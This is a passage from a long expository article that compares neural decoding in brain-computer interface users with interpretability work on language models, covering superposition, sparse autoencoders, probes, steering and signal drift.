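At the start of calibration, the computer moved the cursor to each target by itself while T15 tried to move it the same way. Every two or three seconds, the system refitted a linear decoder to all the data so far. As the decoder's estimates pointed closer to the target, the computer gave him more control. T15 had full control after 34 seconds and reached his first target after 40.

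His best results came more than a year later, after the researchers had adjusted the decoder's speed settings. He then averaged 2.90 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. He was choosing one square from a grid of 196, where a correct choice is worth about 7.6 bits, so he made roughly one correct choice every 2.6 seconds. The best earlier study, with electrodes in the hand area, reported 1.4, 2.2 and 4.16 bits per second for its three participants. T15's cursor control from speech cortex was therefore within the normal range for such implants, although speaking at the same time slowed him down.

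The result does not mean that every part of speech cortex would have worked as well. Singer-Clark and colleagues trained separate decoders on each array and measured the average angle between the decoded direction and the direction of the target. Guessing would give an average of 90 degrees.

| Array used | Average error |
|---|---|
| All four | 39° |
| Upper premotor cortex | 40° |
| Primary motor cortex | 61° |
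| Lower premotor cortex | 75° |
| Area 55b | 88° |

For moving the cursor, one array in upper premotor cortex did almost as well as all four together. The arrays in lower premotor cortex and area 55b, which were the best for speech, contributed little to cursor movement, but all four arrays carried information about clicks. If the surgeons had missed that spot in upper premotor cortex, T15 would probably have had much worse cursor control. Nobody yet knows whether other people have a similar spot in the same place.

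It is also unclear what function the array was reading. The researchers asked T15 to imagine moving a mouse with his hand, among other things, but he often said he used "intuition" instead. The signal may represent an intention to move something in a given direction, independent of any body part.

### Array position still matters

*Motor somatotopy impacts imagery strategy success in human intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Kunigk, Schone and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the other side. The participants were three men with spinal injuries, who each had two arrays in the motor cortex. Two had one array in the hand area and one nearer the midline, in the arm area. The third had both in the hand area. All three attempted to grasp, extend the wrist, bend the elbow and shrug.

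Every array had some channels that responded to each of the four movements, and a decoder using both arrays identified the movement correctly 81 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. But the proportions followed the classic map in the two men with arrays in different areas. More channels in the arm area responded to elbow and shoulder movements, and more in the hand area responded to grasping and wrist movements. Kunigk and colleagues call this a gradient without rigid borders.

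The gradient affected how useful each array was. The men imagined closing a hand to click, and in the same two men a decoder that used only the arm-area array detected clicks at about chance level. The third man could have used either array. For moving the cursor, both arrays worked about equally well in the first two men when they chose their own strategy, but the hand-area array did better when they imagined steering with the wrist. A person may therefore be able to make up for a poorly placed array by imagining a different movement. These comparisons used recordings of the men following a computer-controlled cursor, so they don't show how well each array would have worked with live feedback.

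The results from T15 and from these three men are compatible because localisation in the motor cortex is a matter of degree. The signal for a movement can be present outside the area the homunculus assigns to it, but much weaker there. With enough electrodes, a decoder may be able to use the weak signal, but an implant covers only a few small patches of cortex, so surgeons still need the map.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

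If the same neurons respond to both speech and hand movements, it might seem that a decoder could not tell the two apart. It often can, because different neurons combine the variables in different ways. Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for a neuron's response to combinations of several unrelated variables. Suppose a person sees a shape that is red or green and either a circle or a square, and three neurons respond as follows, with 1 for firing and 0 for silence:

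| Shape | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | 1 − A − B + 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Green circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A responds to circles. Neuron B responds to red circles and green squares, and an AI researcher would call it polysemantic. Neither fires more often for red than for green, so someone who tested each neuron separately would conclude that they carry no information about colour. But together they determine it. The shape is red if both neurons respond or neither does, and green if only one does. A weighted sum of A and B can't distinguish red from green this way, but it can if we add neuron C, which responds only to red circles, as the last column shows.

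Mattia Rigotti and colleagues made a similar point in 2013 with real recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, during a memory task with pictures. After removing single neurons' selectivity for one aspect of the task from the data, they could still decode that aspect from the whole population. Mixed selectivity also helps the brain, because a neuron that responds to a combination, like neuron C, lets later cells use a weighted sum to compute things they otherwise couldn't.

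In interpretability, a list of what each unit responds to can therefore miss a variable encoded across the whole layer. A linear probe can also fail to detect information that is present, as it would with neurons A and B alone.

### Planned sounds that share directions

Even if variables do not have their own neurons, each might have its own direction in the population's activity, at right angles to the others. In *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026) tested this with the speech-implant users T12 and T15. The participants heard nonsense words such as "kahnahsh", waited for a signal, and then tried to say them. Each word had three consonants from a small set, and the vowel was always the same.

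Before the signal, a decoder could already read all three consonants from activity in parts of the premotor cortex, so the brain had evidently planned the whole word. An earlier study of planned eye movements had found that each position in a sequence used its own set of directions in neural activity, perpendicular to those used by the other positions. If speech worked the same way, a decoder trained on the third consonant would not work on the second. In one area of T12's brain, however, when given two trials with different second consonants, such a decoder matched the consonants to the trials correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

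Krasa and colleagues then modelled the activity y for a word as a sum of one pattern for each consonant in its position:

y = β₁(first consonant) + β₂(second consonant) + β₃(third consonant)

With four possible consonants, this needs only 12 patterns instead of one for each of the 64 possible words. In the same area, the model explained 57 per cent of the variation in averaged activity but only 13 per cent in single attempts, so much of the variation in single attempts is noise or something the model leaves out.

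The patterns for the same consonant had a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the second and third positions and 0.30 between the first and second, where 1 means the patterns point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. The first consonant's pattern may be more distinct because the brain has to act on that consonant next.

Overlap of this kind is the interference of superposition. If the patterns have length one, reading a second-position K with its own pattern also picks up 58 per cent of any K in the third position. But the two can still be separated. With only these two patterns to consider, a weighted sum can ignore the unwanted one completely, at the price of multiplying the noise by

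1 / √(1 − 0.58²) ≈ 1.23

That does little harm with two patterns, but the harm grows quickly as patterns become more alike or more numerous. Krasa and colleagues suggest a two-stage decoder that would estimate one position, subtract its contribution, and then read the other.

### From units to directions to curved surfaces

Interpretability researchers have similarly moved away from assigning each function its own place. They first replaced single units with directions. Some now think that single directions are also too small, and that many concepts lie on curves or curved surfaces.

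Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked at the language model Llama 3.1 8B while it processed ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. In each case similar values had nearby activations, and together they traced out a smooth curve or surface. Bhalla and colleagues call such a structure a manifold, and they replace the usual sum of directions with a sum of points:

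x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here m₁ is a position on the first manifold, such as Wednesday on the circle of days, and f₁ gives the corresponding point in activation space. An ordinary feature is the special case where the manifold is a straight line from the origin. The researchers moved activations step by step between neighbouring values, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's output changed smoothly. This is some evidence that the model uses the curve.

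Geometry also shows when ordinary steering should fail. If seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, the point halfway between two neighbouring days is 0.90 from the centre, so steering in a straight line between them stays close to the circle. For days three apart, the halfway point is only 0.22 from the centre, where the activations indicate no day much more strongly than the others.

An SAE could represent such a circle efficiently with a few features that work together like map coordinates, or it could give each day its own feature. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama and found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping features for each curve. On the curve for years, for example, some features responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others represented the decade. Someone who looked at a single feature could easily give it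 a sensible label without noticing the curve.

They argue that this explains several disappointing results with SAEs. Steering with one feature may push the activations off the curve, and different training runs may divide the same curve differently. The explanation fits those results but came after them. A stronger test would be whether editing a whole group of features works where editing single features failed.

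Finding the groups is also difficult. Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. They recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But some features belong to several groups, much like neurons with mixed selectivity. The researchers describe their method as a workaround and say that "manifold" may turn out to be the wrong word.

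*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that some concepts can't be picked out by a single feature. An SAE feature with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary. If temperatures lie along a line from cold through lukewarm to hot, one boundary can separate hot from the rest. Lukewarm is the range where two features are both active, one for everything above cold and one for everything below hot. Requiring features to be active together can't pick out "cold or hot", however many are used, because any combination that includes both extremes also includes lukewarm. This limit applies only to that form of description. The information is still there, and a person could describe the concept as "either of these two features".

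### Comparing SAEs with random directions

Whatever the right unit is, an SAE should do better than chance at finding it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as features are in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active entries for each input, recovered 43 per cent. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered almost every one and the others almost none. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong features,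 though how many it gets wrong depends a good deal on its design.

The researchers then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. The partly random versions scored almost as well on three common tests:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Can another model predict from a feature's label when it is active? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
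| Can a probe read a concept from a few features? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Can one edit a fact without changing related facts? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is less damning than it looks, because "partly random" covers a wide range. In the mildest version, each direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed above 0.8. That leaves a lot of room for learning, since a direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a useful feature at right angles to that starting point. In the smaller of the two models, which has more than 2,000 dimensions, almost any useful feature is nearly at right angles to a random starting point.

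When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. In another kind of SAE, the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. So training does find something, but some tests detect it better than others. In one probing comparison, SAEs with fixed and trained directions both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

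Other work supports that criticism. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests. At some settings, an SAE scored lower on two of its measures the longer it trained. A better measure is the accuracy of a probe that uses a single feature, but even there Chanin estimates that two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference means much. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that common measures of interpretability for image models did not correlate with one another or with a score the team had checked against human judgements.

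### Testing SAEs on practical tasks

Researchers can avoid relying on unreliable benchmarks by testing whether SAEs help with a task that people care about for other reasons. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this by training probes to detect harmful requests to the Gemma 2 model. They disguised some requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and tested the probes on jailbreaks and datasets that had not appeared in training. They expected a probe that used a few SAE features to generalise well, because it would be less able to rely on accidental details of the training data.

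Instead, an ordinary linear probe on all the activations was almost perfect, even on the new data. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

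The SAEs were useful in one respect, revealing that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers corrected this before the main comparison, and the correction probably helped the ordinary probes too. The group still gave basic SAE research a lower priority, citing other teams' negative results as well as its own.

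Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test was not really about SAEs, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a probe that uses only a few of them generalise better. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that such a large gap still suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concept, either because the SAEs were poor or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Both points seem reasonable. The experiment shows that these SAEs were a poor tool for this task, but it can't show which of Nanda's two explanations is correct.

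Marks proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the features' labels and decides which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, he and his colleagues used this approach to stop a classifier of people's professions from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, which makes the result less impressive. He also agreed with a reply that compared SAEs to clustering, in that they group activations in ways that can suggest ideas to a researcher but probably don't reveal the model's "true" directions.

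Simple methods have matched more complex ones in other cases too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that SAEs at first looked promising for spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but that methods without SAEs achieved similar results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described his team's move from trying to understand models completely towards methods it can test on specific safety problems. One of his examples was work by Anthropic in which simple steering worked better than more complex techniques.

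A more recent result favours SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares SAE features with ordinary activations for matching items written in different formal languages. For matches from Lean 4 to three other languages for computer-checked proofs, SAE features scored 0.03, 0.14 and 0.30 higher than ordinary activations, and also did better than comparing the text directly. For programming languages, SAE features scored between 0.007 higher and 0.058 lower than ordinary activations, and comparing the text directly worked better than either. SAE features may therefore be most useful when two texts share a meaning but look very different, though the evidence for this covers only three pairs of proof languages.

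### Separable without being localised

The ordinary probe's success with harmful requests resembles T15's cursor. In both cases, a weighted sum of many signals recovered a variable that had no unit of its own. A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose a layer has two units and stores two features in the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both units respond to both features, so neither feature is localised. With strengths of 1 and 2, the activations are

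1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, 2.2)

Reading with the first direction gives 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.6 × 2.2 = 1, and reading with the second gives 2. Because the directions are at right angles, both readings are exactly right, and one can change either feature without affecting the other. Localisation depends on how the directions align with the units, and separability on how they align with one another. The patterns for planned consonants are an intermediate case, since they overlap but a suitable decoder can still tell them apart.

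The brain studies support this only for reading, because their electrodes only recorded. For writing, place matters much more in the brain, because a stimulating electrode usually also affects nearby cells that carry other variables. Steering an AI model doesn't have this limit, so a scattered feature is no harder to write than one with its own unit. Finding the right direction is the harder problem. The DeepMind results show that labelled examples can be used to find a direction that an SAE misses, but that direction may combine several things that tend to occur together, so steering along it might change more than harmful intent.

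## Do signals stay separate when they occur together?

Most of the experiments so far tested one variable at a time. But people gesture while they talk, and a sentence has a topic, a tense and a tone at once. A readout that works for each variable separately can still fail when the variables occur together, either because their patterns overlap or because the patterns change.

### Overlapping patterns and changing patterns

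Suppose that speech adds the pattern (1, 0) to the activity on two electrodes and a gesture adds the pattern (0.6, 0.8). If a person does both at full strength, the activity is

x = (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)

When speech and a gesture occur together, reading speech with its own pattern gives 1.6 instead of 1, because the two patterns overlap by 0.6. The weights w = (1, −0.75) correct this error. Speech alone then gives 1, a gesture alone gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and both together give 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. As with the planned consonants, the correction adds some noise. Engineers can find these weights without recording speech and gestures together, as long as the training data include gestures without speech.

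Now suppose the gesture's pattern changes to (0.8, 0.6) whenever the person is speaking. Both together produce (1.8, 0.6), and the corrected speech readout gives 1.35. No pair of weights can read the gesture correctly in every case. The first weight has to be zero, or speech alone would register as a gesture. The second weight would then have to be 1.25 for gestures alone and 1.67 for gestures during speech.

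With hundreds of electrodes, a weighted sum may be able to use some part of the gesture's pattern that stays the same when the two behaviours occur together, but engineers can find that part only by recording them together. If too little of the pattern stays the same, the decoder has to identify the context first and then switch weights, which a single weighted sum can't do.

Only the first code is composable. A linear readout can separate its variables unless there are too many for the available dimensions, as with the three features at 120 degrees.

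### Moving both hands

The clearest evidence of a changing code comes from Deo, Willett and colleagues (2024), in *Brain control of bimanual movement enabled by recurrent neural networks*. They worked with T5, the paralysed man whose hand area also responded to speech. He imagined holding a joystick in each hand and tried to push them in step with two cursors on a screen. In some trials one cursor moved, and in others both did. The researchers described the firing rate on each electrode as

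f = b₀ + b_R · (right-hand velocity) + b_L · (left-hand velocity)

where b_R and b_L each have a horizontal and a vertical part. If the code were fixed, the same values of b would fit whether T5 moved one hand or two. They did not:

| Change when both hands move | Right hand | Left hand |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of tuning strength | 12% | 34% |
| Correlation with the one-hand pattern, horizontal | 0.87 | 0.42 |
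| Correlation with the one-hand pattern, vertical | 0.84 | 0.45 |

T5's electrodes were in the left half of the brain, which mainly controls the right hand. When both hands moved, the right hand's pattern stayed nearly the same, but the left hand's became weaker and largely different. As a rough estimate, a readout that used the pattern for the left hand moving alone as its weights would then recover 0.66 × 0.43, or about 28 per cent, of its usual signal. The equivalent readout for the right hand would recover about 75 per cent.

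*Neuronal representation of bimanual arm motor imagery in the motor cortex*, a pilot study of one paralysed person, reports similar changes. When the person imagined moving both arms, neurons' preferred directions shifted and their responses weakened, especially for the arm on the same side as the electrodes.

T5's brain activity also contained a strong signal for which hand was moving, whatever the direction. It accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in one-hand trials, more than the direction of movement did. A linear decoder can't make use of this signal because it can only add it to the velocity, which would push the cursor the same way every time that hand moved. A neural network can use it to select which cursor should move. When Deo and colleagues removed the signal from the data, the linear decoder did no worse, but the network lost most of its advantage.

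When T5 controlled the cursors himself using linear decoders, he failed most trials because trying to move one cursor also moved the other. With a recurrent network, he could steer both at once, and two-hand trials took only slightly longer than one-hand trials. However, he found moving the cursors one after the other more intuitive, and it was also faster.

Linear decoders can also fail when the two hands' patterns overlap and the signal is noisy, so their failure doesn't prove that the code changed. In simulations where only one hand moved at a time, linear decoding got worse as the patterns became more alike. The direct measurements of tuning are better evidence of a change, and they show that the left hand's code depended on what the right hand was doing.

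### Speaking while controlling a cursor

A code that changes with context can also prevent interference. In *Speech-related dorsal motor cortex activity does not interfere with iBCI cursor control*, Stavisky, Willett and colleagues (2020) asked T5 to say short words while he steered a cursor with attempted hand movements. Speech changed the firing rates in his hand area by an average of 6.4 spikes a second when he only spoke, but by 1.85 when he was also controlling the cursor.

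The researchers also calculated how hard each kind of activity would push the cursor if the decoder did no smoothing:

| Activity | Push on the cursor (pixels per second) |
|---|---|
| Moving the cursor | 450 |
| Speaking alone, if the decoder had been on | 137 |
| Speaking while moving the cursor | 36 |

If speaking had simply added its usual neural pattern to the activity that controlled the cursor, it would have pushed the cursor almost four times as hard as it did. T5 reached targets about as quickly when a click prompted him to speak as when he heard the same click and stayed silent. The weaker speech signal interfered less with the cursor, but a speech decoder trained on speech without cursor control would probably have decoded it poorly.

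T15, whose electrodes were in the speech area, had more trouble. Singer-Clark and colleagues found that he took a median of 4.51 seconds to select a target while speaking, compared with 3.37 to 3.51 seconds when silent. Hearing the prompt without answering it made little difference, so the delay came from speaking.

It isn't clear which cause was responsible. The training data for T15's cursor decoder included no speech, so a fixed overlap could explain the delay, and the researchers suggest adding speech to that data. But when they reanalysed the recordings and excluded the electrodes that responded to speech, cursor decoding during speech did not recover. If speech had only added unwanted activity to those electrodes, excluding them should have helped. The cursor signal on the remaining electrodes may have changed, or T15 may have steered less well because he was doing two things at once.

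The two results don't show that the hand area is generally better protected from interference than the speech area. Each comes from one man, and T5 could speak normally while T15 had severe difficulty speaking.

### Speech and gestures from one implant

In *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, Brosler, Liu and colleagues (2026) decoded both behaviours at once, which neither of those experiments did. Their three participants each had a grid of 253 metal discs on the surface of the brain, covering areas for the hand and the face. Each disc picks up the combined activity of thousands of neurons, so it gives a coarser signal than an electrode in a Utah array. Two participants had lost their speech and most movement after strokes in the brainstem, and the third had ALS.

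All three participants first attempted more than 40 kinds of movement, one at a time. A single decoder could tell many of them apart, although it confused movements of the left hand and the legs. One participant then left the trial, and the other two attempted phrases alone, gestures alone, and both at once. Bravo-1r, who had had a stroke, silently mouthed 5 phrases and made slight attempts at 4 gestures, in 12 combinations. Bravo-6, the man with ALS, voiced 10 phrases and imagined 10 gestures, in all 100 combinations. Using every combination prevented a gesture decoder from identifying a gesture by the phrase that came with it, as it could have done if "hello" had always come with a wave.

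Brosler and colleagues gave each electrode an overlap score,

overlap = √(S × G)

where S and G are the strengths of its responses to speech and to gestures, scaled from 0 to 1. An electrode with responses of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6, and one that responds only to speech scores 0. In both men the high scores were in the precentral gyrus, the fold of the brain that contains much of the motor cortex. They covered a wide area in Bravo-6 and a smaller one in Bravo-1r.

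The researchers trained one neural network to recognise phrases and another to recognise gestures. With equal amounts of training data, networks trained on separate behaviours were significantly less accurate on combined trials than those trained on combined trials. The reverse was true when the men only spoke or only gestured. Networks trained on an equal mixture of separate and combined trials stayed accurate on both.

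The difference is easiest to see in missed attempts, where a decoder's output was "rest" although the man was trying to speak or gesture:

| Training data | Bravo-6, one behaviour | Bravo-6, both at once | Bravo-1r, one behaviour | Bravo-1r, both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trials only | 0.0% | 14.5% | 0.8% | 34.9% |
| Separate and combined trials | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.5% |

A decoder also often produced an output during the wrong behaviour, such as a gesture when the man was only speaking, if its training examples of rest came only from periods when the men did nothing. This happened in 30.6 per cent of such trials for Bravo-6 and 76.0 per cent for Bravo-1r. Both rates fell to zero when the researchers added speech-only trials to the gesture decoder's examples of rest and gesture-only trials to the speech decoder's. This is the correction for fixed overlap in the two-electrode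 example, and it needed no trials that combined speech and gesture.

The missed attempts are harder to interpret. Brosler and colleagues suggest that the pattern for each behaviour shifts when the two occur together. That fits the results from T5, but a fixed overlap could also cause the errors. A network trained only on separate behaviours may decode the sum of their patterns badly even if neither pattern changes. The correction for false outputs could also cause misses, because a gesture decoder trained to treat speech as rest might ignore a gesture made during speech. The men may also have attempted both behaviours less consistently because the task was harder. The study is therefore good evidence that the patterns overlap, but weaker evidence that they change when the behaviours are combined.

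Training on combined trials changed which electrodes most influenced the decoder. The researchers estimated each electrode's influence from how much a small change in its signal would change the decoder's error. In Bravo-6, the electrodes that lost the most influence had high overlap scores, and those that gained the most usually had low ones. In Bravo-1r, the largest changes were also in areas of high overlap. Many electrodes that lost influence still contributed to the result, so signals that responded to both behaviours could be useful.

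With mixed training and all the available data, the decoders reached these accuracies on combined trials:

| Participant | Phrases | Phrases, by chance | Gestures | Gestures, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo-6 | 77.5% | 9.1% | 68.8% | 9.1% |
| Bravo-1r | 84.0% | 16.7% | 88.3% | 20% |

These figures come from recordings. In live use, Bravo-6's phrases appeared as text on a screen and his gestures moved an avatar. With only ten choices of each, 70 per cent of phrases and 66 per cent of gestures were correct. If the errors were independent, both would be right in about 46 per cent of attempts, which isn't yet reliable enough for conversation.

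The most encouraging result for composability is that the decoders worked about as well on phrase-gesture pairs missing from their training data as on familiar ones. The researchers withheld every combined trial with a given phrase, trained the gesture decoder on the rest, and tested it on the missing pairs. It identified 66.7 per cent of gestures, compared with 65.8 per cent for familiar pairs. In the equivalent test, the speech decoder scored 80.0 per cent on missing pairs and 79.3 per cent on familiar ones. The decoders needed examples of speaking and gesturing together, but not of each particular combination. If the neural code changes when Bravo-6 does both, it seems to change in much the same way whichever phrase and gesture he combines. The researchers ran this test only with him, because Bravo-1r had too few combinations.

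### Steering one concept among four

Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can generate sentences with any combination of properties. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used grammar rules to produce 382,459 training sentences. Each had four labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (such as science or fantasy). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

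The researchers could also correlate two concepts, such as science and positive sentiment, by adding sentences that contained both, up to the point where the two always occurred together. They then trained probes and several kinds of SAE on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

Without the added correlation, a linear probe for each concept was almost perfect on its own concept and no better than chance on the other three. A single weighted sum could therefore read each concept whatever the rest of the sentence contained, as expected from a fixed code. The probes stayed accurate when the correlation in the training data was 0.5 but got worse at higher correlations. When the correlation is very high, the data contain few examples of science without praise, so a probe can easily learn a mixture of the two.

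Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. For most kinds of SAE, a probe's accuracy improved little after about ten features. For basic ReLU SAEs, it was still rising at 50.

The researchers then steered the models with the SAE feature that best matched each concept. They set it to five times its highest normal value and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how every concept changed. Their selectivity score is

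selectivity = |change in the target| / (sum of |changes| in the values of other concepts)

The table gives the average scores for three kinds of SAE. The shift SAE learns from the differences between pairs of sentences. The numbers 0.1 and 0.9 are the correlations between concepts in the SAEs' training data.

| SAE | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
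| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.25 means that the unwanted changes add up to four times the intended one. That sum covers seven to nine other values, so each changes about half as much as the target on average, which is a large side effect for features that had looked specific to one concept. Pushing a feature to five times its normal maximum may have made the side effects worse. A stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently lower the scores, so the correlation doesn't explain the problem.

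Mueller and colleagues then steered with two features at once. They call two features disjoint if their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. Independence is stricter, because steering one concept must leave the others alone. Suppose two features have these effects on a model:

| Feature steered | Change in science | Change in positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Science | +3 | +1 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.5 | +4 |
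| Both | +3.5 | +5 |

The last row is the sum of the other two, so these features are disjoint but not independent. In the experiments, the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). Sums also predicted the size of paired phosphenes in Argus II users, but much less accurately.

Additive side effects suggest that the features overlap by a fixed amount. If the side effects are additive, a researcher should be able to cancel them the way a linear readout does. In the example, steering with the science feature at full strength and the sentiment feature at minus one-quarter strength would raise science by about 2.9 and leave sentiment unchanged. Mueller and colleagues did not test this and used only positive steering strengths.

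The near-perfect R² also overstates the evidence somewhat. For the shift SAEs, additivity should follow from arithmetic alone, because the researchers steered the last layer and measured the effect with linear probes on that same layer. The other SAEs provide a real test, since several layers lie between the steering and the measurement. But the steering strengths varied fiftyfold, and over that range R² can stay close to 1 despite small interactions. The sentences were also simple and had only four labelled concepts, so a concept's direction might depend more on context in ordinary text.

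### When overlap has no cost

How much a fixed overlap matters depends on how often the features occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two SAE features i and j as

I = ρ × π × M

where ρ is the overlap between their directions, π is the share of inputs on which both are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs.

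| Pair of features | ρ | π | M | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often together, weak | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Rarely together, strong | 0.5 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Never together | 0.9 | 0 | – | 0 |

The first two pairs interfere equally on average, but the second could cause a large error on one input in a hundred. The third pair has the greatest overlap but no interference. Two features reinforce each other in the SAE's reconstruction when I is positive and partly cancel when it is negative. Neither effect is necessarily good or bad for the reconstruction or the model's behaviour.

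The formula assumes that each feature keeps its direction, so it describes fixed overlap and can't detect a changing code. Costa and Tolooshams also show how an SAE's design affects the overlaps it learns. If the SAE must use the same directions for reading and reconstructing, with no other adjustments, training pushes features towards right angles only when they are active together. SAEs with more freedom can keep more of the overlap and compensate in other ways, such as raising the threshold at which a feature becomes active.

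Training therefore does little to make an SAE separate two features that never occur together in its data. If someone later writes a prompt that combines them, or steers towards one while the other is active, any overlap between them could start to cause errors. Decoders trained only on separate speech and gestures may have failed for a similar reason. This is an inference by analogy, but researchers could check it in a language model with the method used for Bravo-6. They would withhold some combinations of concepts from the training data, then test probes and steering on those combinations.

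## Do the same features turn up again across days, people and training runs?

T15's speech decoder kept retraining during his nearly two years of home use, which helps because the signals from an implant change over time. AI models don't have this problem, since their weights stay the same until someone retrains them. But when researchers train a second SAE on the same activations, they often get a partly different list of features.

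### Moving electrodes and drifting neurons

An implant's signal can change even when the neural code doesn't, because the brain moves slightly against the array, scar tissue grows around the contacts, and nearby cells die. On Monday an electrode may record a neuron that fires most for rightward movement, and on Friday it may record a neighbour that fires most for upward movement, even though neither neuron's response has changed. In representational drift, the code itself changes. The electrode still records the same neuron, but the neuron's response gradually changes while the person's behaviour stays the same.

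Either change makes a fixed decoder less accurate, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which one happened. To find out, researchers have to establish that they are still recording the same neuron. They usually do this from the shape of its pulses, but two neurons can have very similar pulses. The distinction matters because only drift is evidence that the brain's own code isn't repeatable.

Electrodes on the surface of the brain are less sensitive to small shifts in their position, because each one records the combined activity of many cells. Ouyang, Walmsley and colleagues (2026), in *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*, followed one man with such electrodes for 25 months. He could still speak, though strangers found him hard to understand. In up to three sessions a week, he repeated 12 syllables such as "bah" and "zoo". His brain's response to the task grew stronger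 for about six months and then levelled off.

A decoder trained on the first six months identified 55.7 per cent of later syllables, compared with 8.3 per cent by chance. Its accuracy fell by about 0.02 percentage points a day, or roughly 11 points over the 554 days of testing. A decoder trained on months 7 to 11 was 65.9 per cent accurate over the following 14 months without retraining, and its accuracy did not decline significantly.

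Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the early changes came from the contact between the electrodes and the tissue. After the sixth month the signal fell by about half relative to the background noise, possibly because of the disease, but the later decoder kept working. This result is encouraging for patients, although it comes from one man whose speech barely worsened during the study. It is weaker evidence against drift, because single neurons could change a good deal without much affecting the sum that each electrode records.

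### Translating Friday's signals into Monday's

The simplest remedy is daily calibration, in which the user attempts some prompted movements or sentences and engineers refit the decoder. This works but takes up the user's time. Background retraining, as in T15's system, avoids this by learning from ordinary use. Engineers can also keep the decoder unchanged and translate the new signals into the form it was trained on, a method called alignment.

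A common method is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons carry dynamically similar signals during action execution and observation* describes the central calculation. With the preparation it needs, the procedure has four steps:

1. Reduce each session's firing rates to a few summary signals. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by finding the weighted sums of neurons that vary most.
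2. Pair up matching moments from the two sessions, such as the start of a reach to the right, so that each row of one table corresponds to the same row of the other.
3. Rescale and recombine the columns of each table so that they have length one and don't overlap. Call the results Q₁ and Q₂.
4. Compute Q₁ᵀQ₂ and split it into U S Vᵀ with a standard method called singular value decomposition. The aligned signals are Q₁U and Q₂V, and the diagonal of S gives the correlation between each pair.

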